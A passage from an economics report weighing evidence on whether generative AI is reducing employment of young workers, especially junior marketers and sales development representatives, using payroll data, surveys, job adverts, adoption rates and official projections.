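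If two causes overlap, the calculation can overstate the effect of whichever one the researchers measured better. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. They also found that firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–2022 later shifted away from juniors by about 1 to 1.3 points more than similar firms did. They couldn't run the same test for AI because they had no comparable data on which firms used it.

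In the Stanford data, by contrast, controlling for remote work shrinks the estimate only from −0.179 to −0.152. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The results may differ because Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the job.

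Remote work can't be the whole explanation. Among jobs that people can't do from home, young workers' employment also grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. These jobs include some that are fairly exposed to AI, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist.

Remote work and AI may also work together. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate tasks that machines can read. An SDR who gets instructions by chat and records every contact in a database leaves a detailed description of the job, and that makes the job easier to hand over to an AI agent. If he is right, nobody can neatly divide the decline between remote work and AI. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence linking graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 to how far their occupations allowed remote work,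 which could fit either account.

### Changes among graduates

Education is the only control that greatly reduces the Stanford estimate by itself, but it is the hardest to interpret. Education may be a rival cause to AI. If school closures during the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, firms would hire fewer of them for graduate jobs, with or without AI. Those jobs also tend to have high AI exposure. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, at most 35% of workers in any occupation are graduates. Researchers who compared jobs only by exposure could therefore mistake the effect of the closures for an effect of AI.

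The share of graduates in an occupation may instead be another measure of its exposure to AI, because degree courses mostly teach codified knowledge, such as how to analyse a market and write up the results, and AI is good at that kind of work. If AI had replaced juniors in every occupation in exact proportion to the occupation's share of graduates, controlling for education would reduce the estimated effect of AI exposure to zero, even though AI had caused the entire decline.

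Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat −0.179 and −0.091 as the two ends of a range. They also compare occupations by the share of workers with degrees. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, young workers' employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which problems specific to graduates can't easily explain. In occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment declined overall and exposure made much less difference, which fits graduate-specific problems better. This second comparison is less informative, though, because none of those occupations is in the least exposed fifth.

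Comparing graduates with one another helps rule out some other causes. *Graduating into Disruption* reports that new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects lost ground in both employment and pay. A problem affecting all graduates equally wouldn't produce that pattern, though a slump in the industries that usually hire from those subjects could.

Frank and colleagues matched graduates with 3 million university course outlines and found that, after ChatGPT's release, those whose courses covered more AI-exposed skills found their first jobs faster. This finding is less favorable to the AI explanation, because these graduates should have found jobs more slowly if AI had made their skills worthless to employers. But the differences were small, the course outlines dated from 2017 or earlier, and students who choose such courses may differ from others in ways that help them find work.

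### A general hiring slowdown

A hiring freeze hurts the youngest workers most even if firms treat every age group the same. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. After a year without hiring or layoffs, the 22-to-25 group is 25% smaller because nobody has replaced those who turned 26. Other age groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

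If this explains the decline, adverts for junior and senior jobs should have fallen together. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that both fell together in the most exposed occupations, and that junior adverts stabilized sooner. According to Frank and colleagues, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) also found that US adverts for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates.

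However, a hiring freeze that hit all occupations equally would also shrink young employment in jobs less exposed to AI. A slowdown would produce a gap between more and less exposed jobs only if it were worse in the exposed ones, or if those jobs depended more on new hires in their early twenties. The second condition partly holds. A warehouse can hire people at 18, so each year some of its 21-year-olds turn 22 and join the age group that starts at 22 without the warehouse hiring anyone. A marketing department that hires only graduates doesn't gain young workers this way.

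Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could matter, but they find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree. They also find one among 18-to-21-year-olds, though that sample is smaller and its results are more volatile.

The size of the recent decline in young workers' employment doesn't prove that AI caused it, because similar declines followed recessions before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used the US Census Bureau's employer records to compare 22-to-24-year-olds with 35-to-44-year-olds. By late 2025, young workers' employment in industries exposed to generative AI had fallen by about 16% relative to other industries, after subtracting the corresponding change for older workers. The equivalent declines were about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–2009 recession.

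In the earlier periods, though, employment in exposed industries also fell for older workers, whereas recently their employment held steady or rose slightly. The recent decline among young workers is also well outside the usual range for periods without a recession, which ran from a fall of about 8% to a rise of 9%. Anyone who blames a general slowdown has to explain why employment fell as much as in a recession for young office workers but not for their older colleagues.

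Problems affecting whole sectors may explain the gap. Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries within the same broad sector, and gaps at least as large as the real one appeared about 12% of the time. Their data therefore can't clearly separate the effect of AI exposure from that of, say, a weak period for finance or information companies.

### Why a national survey shows a smaller gap

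The American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, is a useful check on whether ADP's customers are typical. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 percentage points in the survey, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The margin of error for the survey's estimate runs from a gap of 5.5 points to one of 1.1 points in the other direction. Counting only full-time employees, as the ADP study does, hardly changes the result.

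The two sources' results are much closer for office work. The table compares them by sector. Negative numbers mean that employment grew less in the most exposed occupations.

| Sector | American Community Survey | ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −0.213 | −0.231 |
| Education, health and public administration | +0.245 | −0.074 |

The close match in the first row is reassuring, although the survey's margin of error there is wide (about 7 to 35 points). The disagreement comes mostly from schools, health care and government, where the survey shows young workers' employment growing faster in more exposed jobs.

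Part of the disagreement may come from the survey. In 2024, the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered how many people each respondent represents. The Bureau advises users to compare percentages instead of totals where possible, but the Stanford comparison depends on changes in totals. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted each respondent equally, the survey's overall gap grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points. That is still far below ADP's 13.2, so the gap for the whole economy is probably smaller than the one in ADP's data.

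For junior marketers and SDRs, the answer depends partly on the employer's sector. The sources agree on the sectors that include software companies and advertising agencies, but they give opposite results for the one that includes hospitals.

### Studies that find little or no effect

The most detailed evidence against an AI effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of AI chatbots in late 2024 and linked the answers to official employment records. The survey covered eleven occupations exposed to AI, including marketing professionals. Workers who used chatbots had fared no differently from those who didn't. The study found no significant effect in any of the occupations, and its results rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%.

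An average could hide a large change among juniors. If juniors worked a tenth of a firm's hours, cutting their hours by 20% would lower the total by only 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard also checked early-career workers separately. Employment of these workers had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is strong evidence that using chatbots didn't cause the Danish decline before 2025.

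The study could still have missed effects that came later or spread beyond the firms using AI. Its data stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do much of a junior's job. About 40% of workers at workplaces that offered no encouragement, tools or training had used chatbots anyway, so the study is partly comparing workplaces with more chatbot use to workplaces with less. The comparison would also miss firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, or because they had lost customers to a rival with AI. Bonin and colleagues, whose Danish data run to late 2025, found that small firms reduced hiring after adopting AI.

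The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, looks at the whole US economy. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* explains that the lab tracked how the mix of occupations changed over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted the lab as saying that the labor market "largely reflects stability". In a later update, covered by Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, the lab still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than after earlier technologies arrived, but not dramatically.

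Such a broad measure could miss the entire decline among young workers. In the ADP sample, their shortfall comes to at most about 1.2% of all jobs (their 10% share of jobs × the 57% of those jobs in exposed occupations × the 21% shortfall there). If firms gave those jobs to older people in the same occupations, the mix of occupations wouldn't change. Yale's result is good evidence against mass displacement, but we can learn very little from it about entry-level jobs.

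Studies based on the Current Population Survey have a different problem, which is that the survey's samples of young workers are small. In one such study, described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI.

Using the same survey, Meng and Chen found a relative decline of only about 2% for young workers in exposed occupations up to June 2025, but the sample was so small that they could reliably detect only declines of about 11% or more. From July 2025 to September 2026, the decline averaged about 12%. A researcher who stopped in June 2025 would have reported no clear effect, and could have missed a decline nearly as large as the one that followed.

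Even the later figure depends on how the data are weighted. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the decline shrank to 2% and was no longer statistically significant. The decline in the employer records held up under a similar change of method. These results come from a November 2026 revision, so older summaries of the paper may be out of date.

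## Finding the figures for marketing and sales jobs

The 19% kept-pace gap is an average across many occupations, so it may not hold for marketing coordinators or sales development representatives (SDRs). Few figures cover these jobs directly. Most cover workers of all ages, whole industries, or people with "manager" in their job titles.

### Young marketing and sales managers

The closest thing to a direct figure is a chart in the Stanford study that tracks marketing and sales managers as one group, broken down by age. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in these jobs had declined by September 2025. The pattern was much like that for software developers and customer service representatives, but the decline was smaller. Employment of young software developers was down nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022.

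The August 2026 version extends the chart to June 2026. Both kinds of manager belong to the second most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in that fifth grew about 14.5 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. The difference was 17.9 points for the most exposed fifth, which includes most junior marketers. Controlling for interest rates, education and remote work shrinks the 14.5 points to about 5, which could easily be due to chance.

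Employment of 41-to-49-year-olds grew 6.5 percentage points more in the second most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. But these averages also include lawyers, graphic designers and hotel desk clerks, so they are only a rough guide to marketing and sales.

A 23-year-old manager is a poor stand-in for an SDR, who manages nobody and hasn't been promoted yet. If firms started promoting people at 26 instead of 25, the number of managers aged 22 to 25 would fall even if firms hired as many beginners as before. The chart could also fail to show a loss of entry-level jobs, because a software company that halves its SDR team may keep the young manager who runs it.

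Job titles add to the confusion. ADP works out occupations mainly from titles, and many firms call people managers who manage no one, such as an account manager who looks after existing customers. Sales managers outnumber general and operations managers in the ADP sample, but the government's survey of employers found more than five times as many general and operations managers (3,503,020) as sales managers (637,080) (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026).

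ADP's sample has a large share of manufacturers and wholesalers, which employ many sales managers, but that can hardly explain such a reversal. ADP has probably classified many ordinary salespeople as sales managers. The chart may therefore include some junior salespeople after all, but the chart alone doesn't show how many.

### Using the data behind the charts

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, last updated on 21 October 2026, draws on data for more than 730 occupations but has individual charts for only four: software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that anyone can download the occupation-level results behind the study's figures.

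Those results should make it possible to work out the kept-pace gap for marketing specialists alone, but the number of people is small. The dashboard's sample had 4.6 million workers in November 2022, of whom 7.4%, or about 340,000, were aged 22 to 25. Marketing specialists make up roughly 0.6% of US employees. If their share of the young workers in the sample is similar, the sample includes about 2,000 young marketing specialists. By the same reasoning, it includes fewer than 200 young telemarketers.

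One large employer that changed the job titles of 100 marketing coordinators could therefore move the figure for young marketing specialists by about 5%, so a change of that size in a single month is very weak evidence. A decline that lasted a year and also appeared among public relations specialists would be much more convincing.

### What the official counts show

Government counts cover far more people, but the detailed ones don't separate workers by age. The table gives the main figures for marketing specialists and telemarketers. The employer survey is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of about 1.1 million workplaces. The household figures come from FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's free database.

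| Group | Source | Earlier count | Later count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing specialists, including market research analysts | Employer survey | 846,370 (May 2023) | 899,580 (May 2025) | +6% |
| Men working full time as marketing specialists | Household survey | 164,000 (2023) | 145,000 (2025) | −12% |
| Telemarketers | Employer survey | 485,650 (1999) | 258,060 (May 2011) | −47% |
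| Telemarketers | Employer survey | 258,060 (May 2011) | 81,580 (May 2023) | −68% |

A comparison that starts in 2019 would have to account for the pandemic and for changes in how the Bureau classifies jobs and calculates its estimates. The rows for marketing specialists avoid both problems, but they start six months after ChatGPT's release.

The 6% growth in marketing specialists is good evidence against a collapse of the whole occupation, but it is little evidence about juniors. If 10% of marketing specialists were aged 22 to 25 in May 2023, and their number then fell by 19%, that would take only 1.9% off the total. The occupation would still have grown by 6% if the number of older marketers had risen by about 9%.

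The survey is also slow to show change. The May 2025 estimate combines six rounds of answers, the oldest from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Bureau updates each workplace's total employment, but it has to infer much of the mix of jobs from older answers. If an agency reported ten marketers in November 2022 and has since replaced four with AI, the May 2025 figure may not show it.

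Juniors tend to be the lowest paid, so pay at the low end can hint at how they are doing. Between May 2023 and May 2025, median pay for marketing specialists rose by 5.5% to $78,760, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics and O*NET's *National Wages 13-1161.00*. Pay rose by 8% to $43,390 at the 10th percentile, below which the lowest-paid tenth of workers fall, and by 10% to $58,350 at the 25th percentile.

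A rise in 10th percentile pay could mean that firms are paying beginners more or that they are hiring fewer of them. If an occupation loses its lowest-paid workers, the 10th percentile rises even if nobody gets a raise.

The household survey suggests the opposite trend, though its figures cover only men who work full time. Their number rose from 135,000 in 2021 to 164,000 in 2023, then fell to 145,000, slightly below the 2022 level of 147,000. Samples this small are noisy, so some or all of the fall could be due to chance.

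The two surveys also seem to classify jobs differently. Even if women held two-thirds of the full-time jobs, the household survey would imply only about 435,000 marketing specialists, less than half the employers' figure. Marketing workers may describe their jobs in ways that put them in another category, such as marketing manager. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* defines a marketing specialist as someone who researches markets and gathers information to plan campaigns, which only loosely fits a coordinator who schedules emails and books event venues.

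Comparing figures from different official sources can make employment appear to fall when it hasn't. O*NET's *National Employment Trends 13-1161.00* lists 941,700 marketing specialists in 2024, a figure from the government's employment projections. The employer survey lists 899,580 for May 2025, which looks like a loss of about 42,000 jobs in about a year. The projections are probably higher because they include self-employed people, whom the employer survey leaves out.

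### The long decline of telemarketing

Telemarketers are the official occupation closest to an SDR who spends the day on the phone. Their numbers have fallen sharply, but almost all of the measured decline came before ChatGPT. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* gives 485,650 telemarketers, and its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* gives 258,060, a fall of about 5% a year. Employment then fell by about 9% a year, to 81,580 in May 2023, the bureau's figure in the table.

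A change of definition doesn't explain the decline. In 1999, the occupation covered people who solicited orders by phone. The later definition also includes people who solicit donations, which should have raised the count.

Further losses can be blamed on AI only if the decline has sped up. Three more years at 9% a year would bring the number of telemarketers to about 61,000 in May 2026, so only a count well below that would suggest that something new was happening. The government expects a slower decline of about 2.5% a year, from 67,400 in 2024 to 52,500 in 2034, according to O*NET's *National Employment Trends 41-9041.00*.

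Even the current number of telemarketers is uncertain. Data USA's *Telemarketers*, a page on a public data website, puts it at 27,458 in 2024, less than half the figure in the government's projections for that year. The page also labels a 72.2% fall since 2014 "average annual growth", but that is the change over the whole ten years.

### Advertising firms can shrink while marketing jobs grow

In August 2026, Goldman Sachs economists found employment "sharply below trend" in the advertising services, call center, software publishing and management consulting industries, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* (2026). The article gives percentages only for call centers. Goldman also examined more than 800 occupations and found that AI's pressure on hiring was strongest for entry-level workers but fairly small across the whole labor market,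 according to City AM's *Goldman*.

"Below trend" means below the level an industry would have reached if it had kept growing at its past rate. Suppose an industry had 500,000 jobs and was growing by 3% a year. At that rate, it would have about 554,000 jobs after three and a half years. If it had 490,000 instead, employment would be about 12% below trend, although the industry had lost only 2% of its jobs.

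The result depends heavily on the years used to draw the trend. If those years include an unusual boom, such as the growth in online advertising during the pandemic, a return to normal looks like a loss.

Below-trend employment in advertising is compatible with the 6% growth in marketing specialists, because the first figure covers an industry and the second an occupation. When a furniture maker stops using an agency and hires its own coordinator, the advertising industry loses a job, but the total number of marketing jobs may not fall. The shortfall in advertising doesn't measure how many junior marketers AI has displaced, because most marketers don't work for agencies, the industry also employs designers, media buyers and accountants, and it has gone through mergers.

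Goldman's more recent statements are about marketing as a field. On 5 December 2026, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman's Sarah Dong had named marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology among the fields where AI is hurting employment. Dong wrote that AI's effect on the labor market had become "increasingly visible in recent months". In August, Goldman had described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, but by late October Goldman wrote in a memo that the effects had reached finance, telecoms and administrative services.

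This supports the view that AI is reducing employment in marketing, but it doesn't show whether one job in fifty has gone or one in five.

### The same industries in other countries

Comparisons with other countries help to rule out causes specific to the US, such as the change in how American firms deduct software costs. PYMNTS reports that call center employment was 39% below trend in the US, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany. A cause that affected only American employers can't explain the Canadian and German shortfalls.

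Other causes common to all three countries could still explain the figures. Call centers have been moving to places with lower wages for decades, and customers increasingly solve problems through websites and apps. The figures are also better evidence about customer service than about SDRs, because most call center staff answer questions from existing customers, while SDRs phone strangers.

Goldman also found that since the second half of 2022, job openings had grown more slowly in industries more exposed to AI, and that the relationship was strongest in Germany, Australia and the US. That period starts months before ChatGPT's release, when interest rates were already rising.

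The best foreign evidence on marketing is still Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey, which found no significant effect among marketing professionals up to the end of 2024.

### Reading job adverts

Job adverts should show a fall in junior hiring sooner than employment figures do, because a firm stops advertising before its team shrinks. The usual starting point is the job site Indeed's index of adverts. The *Marketing Jobs Report* (2026), by the marketing consultancy Trust Insights, pairs it with ADP's employment index for professional services. Both indexes are on FRED.

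The professional services category includes law firms, accountants and engineers, so advertising agencies are only a small part of the total. It doesn't include a marketing coordinator at a hospital. Someone who wants to follow junior marketing or sales jobs needs job adverts sorted by both occupation and the experience required.

Even sorted adverts can mislead, because an index of open adverts depends on how long each one stays up. Suppose a software firm hires 12 SDRs a year and takes a month to fill each post, so it has one advert open on average. If many graduates are looking for work and the firm fills each post in two weeks, the average drops to half an advert. The index would fall by 50%, although the firm hired just as many people. If the firm instead became fussier and took two months to fill each post, the index would rise to double its original level.

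This matters especially for entry-level jobs, which fill faster when more people apply. A poor market for graduates can make adverts disappear sooner, which makes any decline in hiring look larger than it is.

The experience level in an advert is also unreliable, because some firms call a job "entry-level" but ask for two years in sales. If AI takes over the simplest tasks, a firm may keep the SDR title but start asking for experience. A count by title would then show no change, even though graduates would have one fewer job to apply for. A count by required experience would show the change, but only if the firm stated the requirement in the advert.

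Researchers at the New York Fed found that US adverts for junior and senior jobs had fallen at similar rates in AI-exposed occupations as a whole. If adverts for sales development representatives (SDRs) fell much faster than adverts for account executives, that would be better evidence of displacement than a similar fall in both.

### Freelancers felt it first

Some of the earliest evidence that generative AI was reducing demand for human workers came from freelancing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hui and colleagues (2023) and Demirci and colleagues (2025) that found significant effects on online freelance platforms. Those findings are dated because they cover the period when chatbots were new and much weaker. The more recent Remote Labor Index excludes content writing because AI could already do many of those projects.

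Freelance writing is easy to replace because the client buys one piece of work at a time. Suppose a shop pays a freelancer $200 for each of ten blog posts a month. If the owner decides AI's posts are good enough, the freelancer loses $2,000 a month, starting with the next order. The owner doesn't have to dismiss anyone, reorganize a team or find someone to take over the freelancer's other duties. The work also comes with a written brief, which an AI model also needs.

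The tasks in an employee's job are harder to separate. A marketing coordinator who spends a quarter of the week writing posts also books venues, chases designers and answers questions from the sales team. If AI takes over all the writing, the firm saves ten hours of a 40-hour week, which isn't enough to eliminate the job. A firm with four such coordinators could manage with three, but it would probably wait for one to leave before cutting the fourth job.

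Freelance markets are therefore a useful early sign of which tasks clients will hand to AI, but a poor guide to how many employees will lose their jobs. They are more informative about a junior copywriter, whose work is much like a freelancer's, than about a coordinator. They are least informative about SDRs, because an SDR uses the company's own customer database and must be available when a prospect calls back.

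Losses in freelance work or employment may also be partly offset by gains in the other. A firm might lay off a staff writer and pay a freelancer to edit AI drafts, so that freelance work grows as employment falls. Or it might give its coordinator an AI model and stop hiring freelancers, which could make the coordinator's job safer. Predicting employment from freelance figures requires knowing which of these is more common.

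Official statistics would barely show a collapse in freelance writing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics employer survey counts 47,940 writers and authors, but all of them are employees, so the number wouldn't change if a self-employed copywriter lost every client.

### Where the SDR evidence runs out

The evidence of harm is somewhat stronger for marketing than for sales. Goldman's economists name marketing as a field under pressure, and advertising employment is below trend. In sales, the official occupation closest to SDR work has been shrinking since long before ChatGPT, so its decline is hard to interpret. The Stanford chart of managers combines the two fields, so it can't be used to compare them. But researchers have measured marketing more often, which may explain the stronger evidence better than any real difference between the jobs.

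ADP's sample isn't ideal for finding SDRs. Manufacturers account for 23.3% of its records. The information sector, which includes software publishers, accounts for only 3.4%, although some software firms are classified under professional services. A young sales representative in the data is therefore quite likely to sell goods for a manufacturer or wholesaler, and AI might affect that job very differently from an SDR job at a software company.

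Regional figures give one indirect clue. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. If many software SDRs work on the West Coast, they may have done worse than the national average. But the West also has many of the technology firms that cut back after 2022, so the technology slump, rather than AI, could explain the regional pattern.

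ADP may already have the missing figures, since some job titles in its files are as specific as "Search engine optimization specialist". If SDRs and account executives have their own titles there, ADP could calculate the ratio of young SDRs to account executives needed to test the forecast for SDRs.

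## Estimating how soon

A forecast about jobs in 2030 depends on three dates: when AI can do the work, when firms start using it, and when they employ fewer people as a result. AI's abilities have advanced fastest. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from paid freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. But an AI agent that writes good cold emails has no effect on jobs at a firm that hasn't bought it, and a firm that buys one in January may still have the same sales team in December. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better AI doesn't automatically lead to job losses is about firms, not about what AI can do.

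### How quickly firms are adopting AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025, the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. That jump reflects the broader question rather than a surge in AI use, so the two series can't be read as a single trend.

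Under the broader question, AI use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the Census results. The Bureau then changed the wording again. An executive order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have made much difference.

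That is a rise of about 0.7 percentage points a month, and at that pace half of US firms would be using AI by late 2029. Most firms are very small, though, and have no SDRs. Among firms with at least 250 employees, use rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October, by Willison's six-survey averages. At that pace, half of these larger firms would be using AI by around the middle of 2027. Use varies as much by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use in early May 2026 at 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software publishers, and around 14% in retail.

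More firms use AI in sales and marketing than in any other part of the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% of the firms using AI applied it there, based on a longer set of questions that the Bureau asked between November 2025 and early 2026. Since 18% of firms used AI at all, about 9% of all firms used it in sales and marketing. If the 52% has held, that share of all firms had reached about 13% by November 2026.

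Most of this use was limited. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks. Among firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. A marketing department can therefore count as an adopter if one coordinator asks a chatbot for email subject lines.

Other measures give much higher numbers because they count different things, so "most companies already use AI" and "only a quarter do" can both be correct. Ramp, which provides company cards, found that 55.9% of its business customers paid for an AI product in September 2026 (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), but its customers aren't a random sample of US firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025, which can happen without their employers adopting it. In a survey of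 nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

So far, few firms connect AI with any change in headcount. In Census responses from winter 2025–26, 2.0% said AI had reduced their total employment over the past six months and 2.3% said it had increased it. According to Tabarrok, both shares were slightly higher two years earlier, at 2.6% and 2.8%, when far fewer firms used AI.

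These answers count firms, not jobs, and a manager who left two vacancies unfilled may well answer "no change". Only about a tenth of the businesses responded. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found that firms using AI in more business functions were more likely to report cuts, a hint that the figure could rise.

Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own AI adoption, at least over six months. According to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis check described by TechInformed, just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. Their expectations in 2023 had been too high. The survey's six-month expectations are therefore a reasonable guide to the near future, but not to whether a firm will still want a junior marketer in 2029.

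### How a team can shrink without layoffs

Once a firm has adopted AI, turnover determines how quickly its headcount can fall without dismissals. Suppose a share s of the team leaves each year and the firm replaces only a share h of the people who leave. After a year, the team is this fraction of its former size:

1 − s(1 − h)

If 40% of a team leaves each year and the firm replaces half of them, the team ends each year at 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 of its size at the start of that year. After three years it is at 0.8³, or about 51%, of its original size, without any layoffs.

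Reliable figures for SDR turnover are hard to find, but turnover across the whole economy is a rough substitute. In *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported 5.1 million separations for July 2026, or about 61 million a year at that rate. That is about 38% of the roughly 160 million wage and salary jobs, which happens to be close to the 40% in the example.

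SDR teams probably lose people faster than that, because an SDR who becomes an account executive leaves the team without leaving the firm. Half of a team leaves each year if SDRs stay in the post for two years on average, and two-thirds leave if they stay for 18 months. The table shows what is left of a team after three years if the firm replaces half of those who leave.

| Share leaving each year | What the figure describes | Team left after three years |
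|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | Marketing specialists of all ages leaving the occupation | 88% |
| 38% | US employees leaving their employer | 53% |
| 50% | SDRs who stay two years on average | 42% |
| 67% | SDRs who stay 18 months on average | 30% |

The 8.6% comes from the official job outlook, BLS's *Market Research Analysts*, which projects 87,200 openings a year for market research analysts and marketing specialists. About 6,300 of those come from growth. The other 80,900, or 8.6% of the occupation's 941,700 jobs, replace people who leave the occupation. The rate is much lower than the other figures because it doesn't count marketers who move from one firm to another.

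One software firm can halve its SDR team through turnover in three years, but US firms together couldn't halve the number of marketers in that time without layoffs. Marketers can move to another firm only if that firm is hiring. If every firm stopped hiring marketers, the total would fall only as people left marketing altogether. At 8.6% a year, those exits would shrink the occupation by about 24% in three years.

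Juniors are an exception because people don't stay junior. People who will be 22 to 25 in May 2030 were 18 to 21 in May 2026, when few of them had started an office career. Their employment in 2030 depends almost entirely on whom firms hire in the meantime.

The delays add up. Suppose AI can do most of an SDR's job by January 2027, and firms with 60% of SDR jobs adopt it a year later. Each year, 40% of their SDRs leave, and the firms hire replacements for only half of them. By May 2030, their teams would be about 41% smaller, and the total number of SDRs would be down by about 24%. Even if those firms stopped hiring SDRs completely, the total would fall by only about 42%. Halving the total by May 2030 would take layoffs, wider adoption or an earlier start. Some firms did start earlier, including Vercel in 2025.

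### Extending the gap in a straight line

The kept-pace gap for 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed jobs widened by four points in the eleven months to June 2026, when it reached 19%. At that pace, it would widen by another 17 points by May 2030 (47 months × 4/11), to about 36%. It wouldn't reach 50% until the summer of 2033.

The estimate depends on rounding and on the start date. The 15% and 19% are rounded, so the gap could have widened by anywhere from three to five points, which would put it at 32% to 40% in May 2030. Starting from November 2022 also gives about 40%, because the gap grew a little faster on average over the whole period than in its last eleven months. These figures show no sign that the gap grew faster as the models improved.

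The line assumes that whatever widened the gap will continue at the same strength, so it isn't a forecast. Some causes may have nothing to do with AI. If remote work or weaker preparation among graduates explains part of the gap, that part could stop growing while the part caused by AI keeps growing, or the reverse. The line also describes exposed occupations as a group, not marketing or sales alone.

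The gap would widen faster if AI agents became reliable enough for managers to stop reading every email. In the earlier cost example, checking one message in ten instead of every message roughly halved the cost of a useful meeting. A recession could also speed up the change, since a firm that has to cut costs has a reason to try running its sales team with fewer beginners.

It would widen more slowly if firms found they were running out of people to promote to account executive, or if young people accepted lower pay. Cheap outreach could also open enough new markets to keep SDRs busy. The widening will probably slow eventually, because the firms most willing to replace juniors will have done so first.

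For the gap to reach 50% by May 2030, firms would have to cut hiring much more sharply than they have so far. In the earlier example of 100 young SDRs, 55 left or turned 26 each year. At that rate, almost everyone in the group has left within four years, so the gap ends up about as large as the shortfall in hiring. A 19% gap after 43 months therefore means firms hired about 20% fewer young people than they needed to keep pace. For the gap to reach 50% by then, the shortfall would have to jump to about 51% immediately and stay there. A manager who used to hire ten graduates a year and now hires eight would have to hire only five.

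### What the official projections assume

Government forecasters expect much smaller changes. In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected in *Employment Projections* (2026) that total US employment would grow by 3.5% between 2025 and 2035, while employment in sales occupations would fall by 1.4%. BLS attributed the fall to e-commerce and AI tools in the sales process. Its previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, showed a 2.0% fall in sales occupations, so the official outlook for sales did not worsen after a year of better AI models.

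*Fastest declining occupations*, from BLS, projects a muchRger decline for telemarketers, from 60,900 jobs in 2025 to 47,800 in 2035. That is a drop of 21.4%, or about 2.4% a year. The official count for 2024 was 67,400, so the occupation seems to have shrunk by almost 10% in one year. Part of that drop could be a data revision. If the whole drop is real, telemarketing jobs are declining about four times as fast as projected, and about as fast as they were before ChatGPT.

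BLS projects that employment of market research analysts and marketing specialists will grow 7% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Its earlier projections were higher, at 20% for 2018–28, according to an archived BLS page, and 13% for 2022–32, as quoted in Career Girls' *Market Researcher*. AI may have contributed to the drop in projected growth, but an occupation that has already grown a lot also has less room to keep growing quickly.

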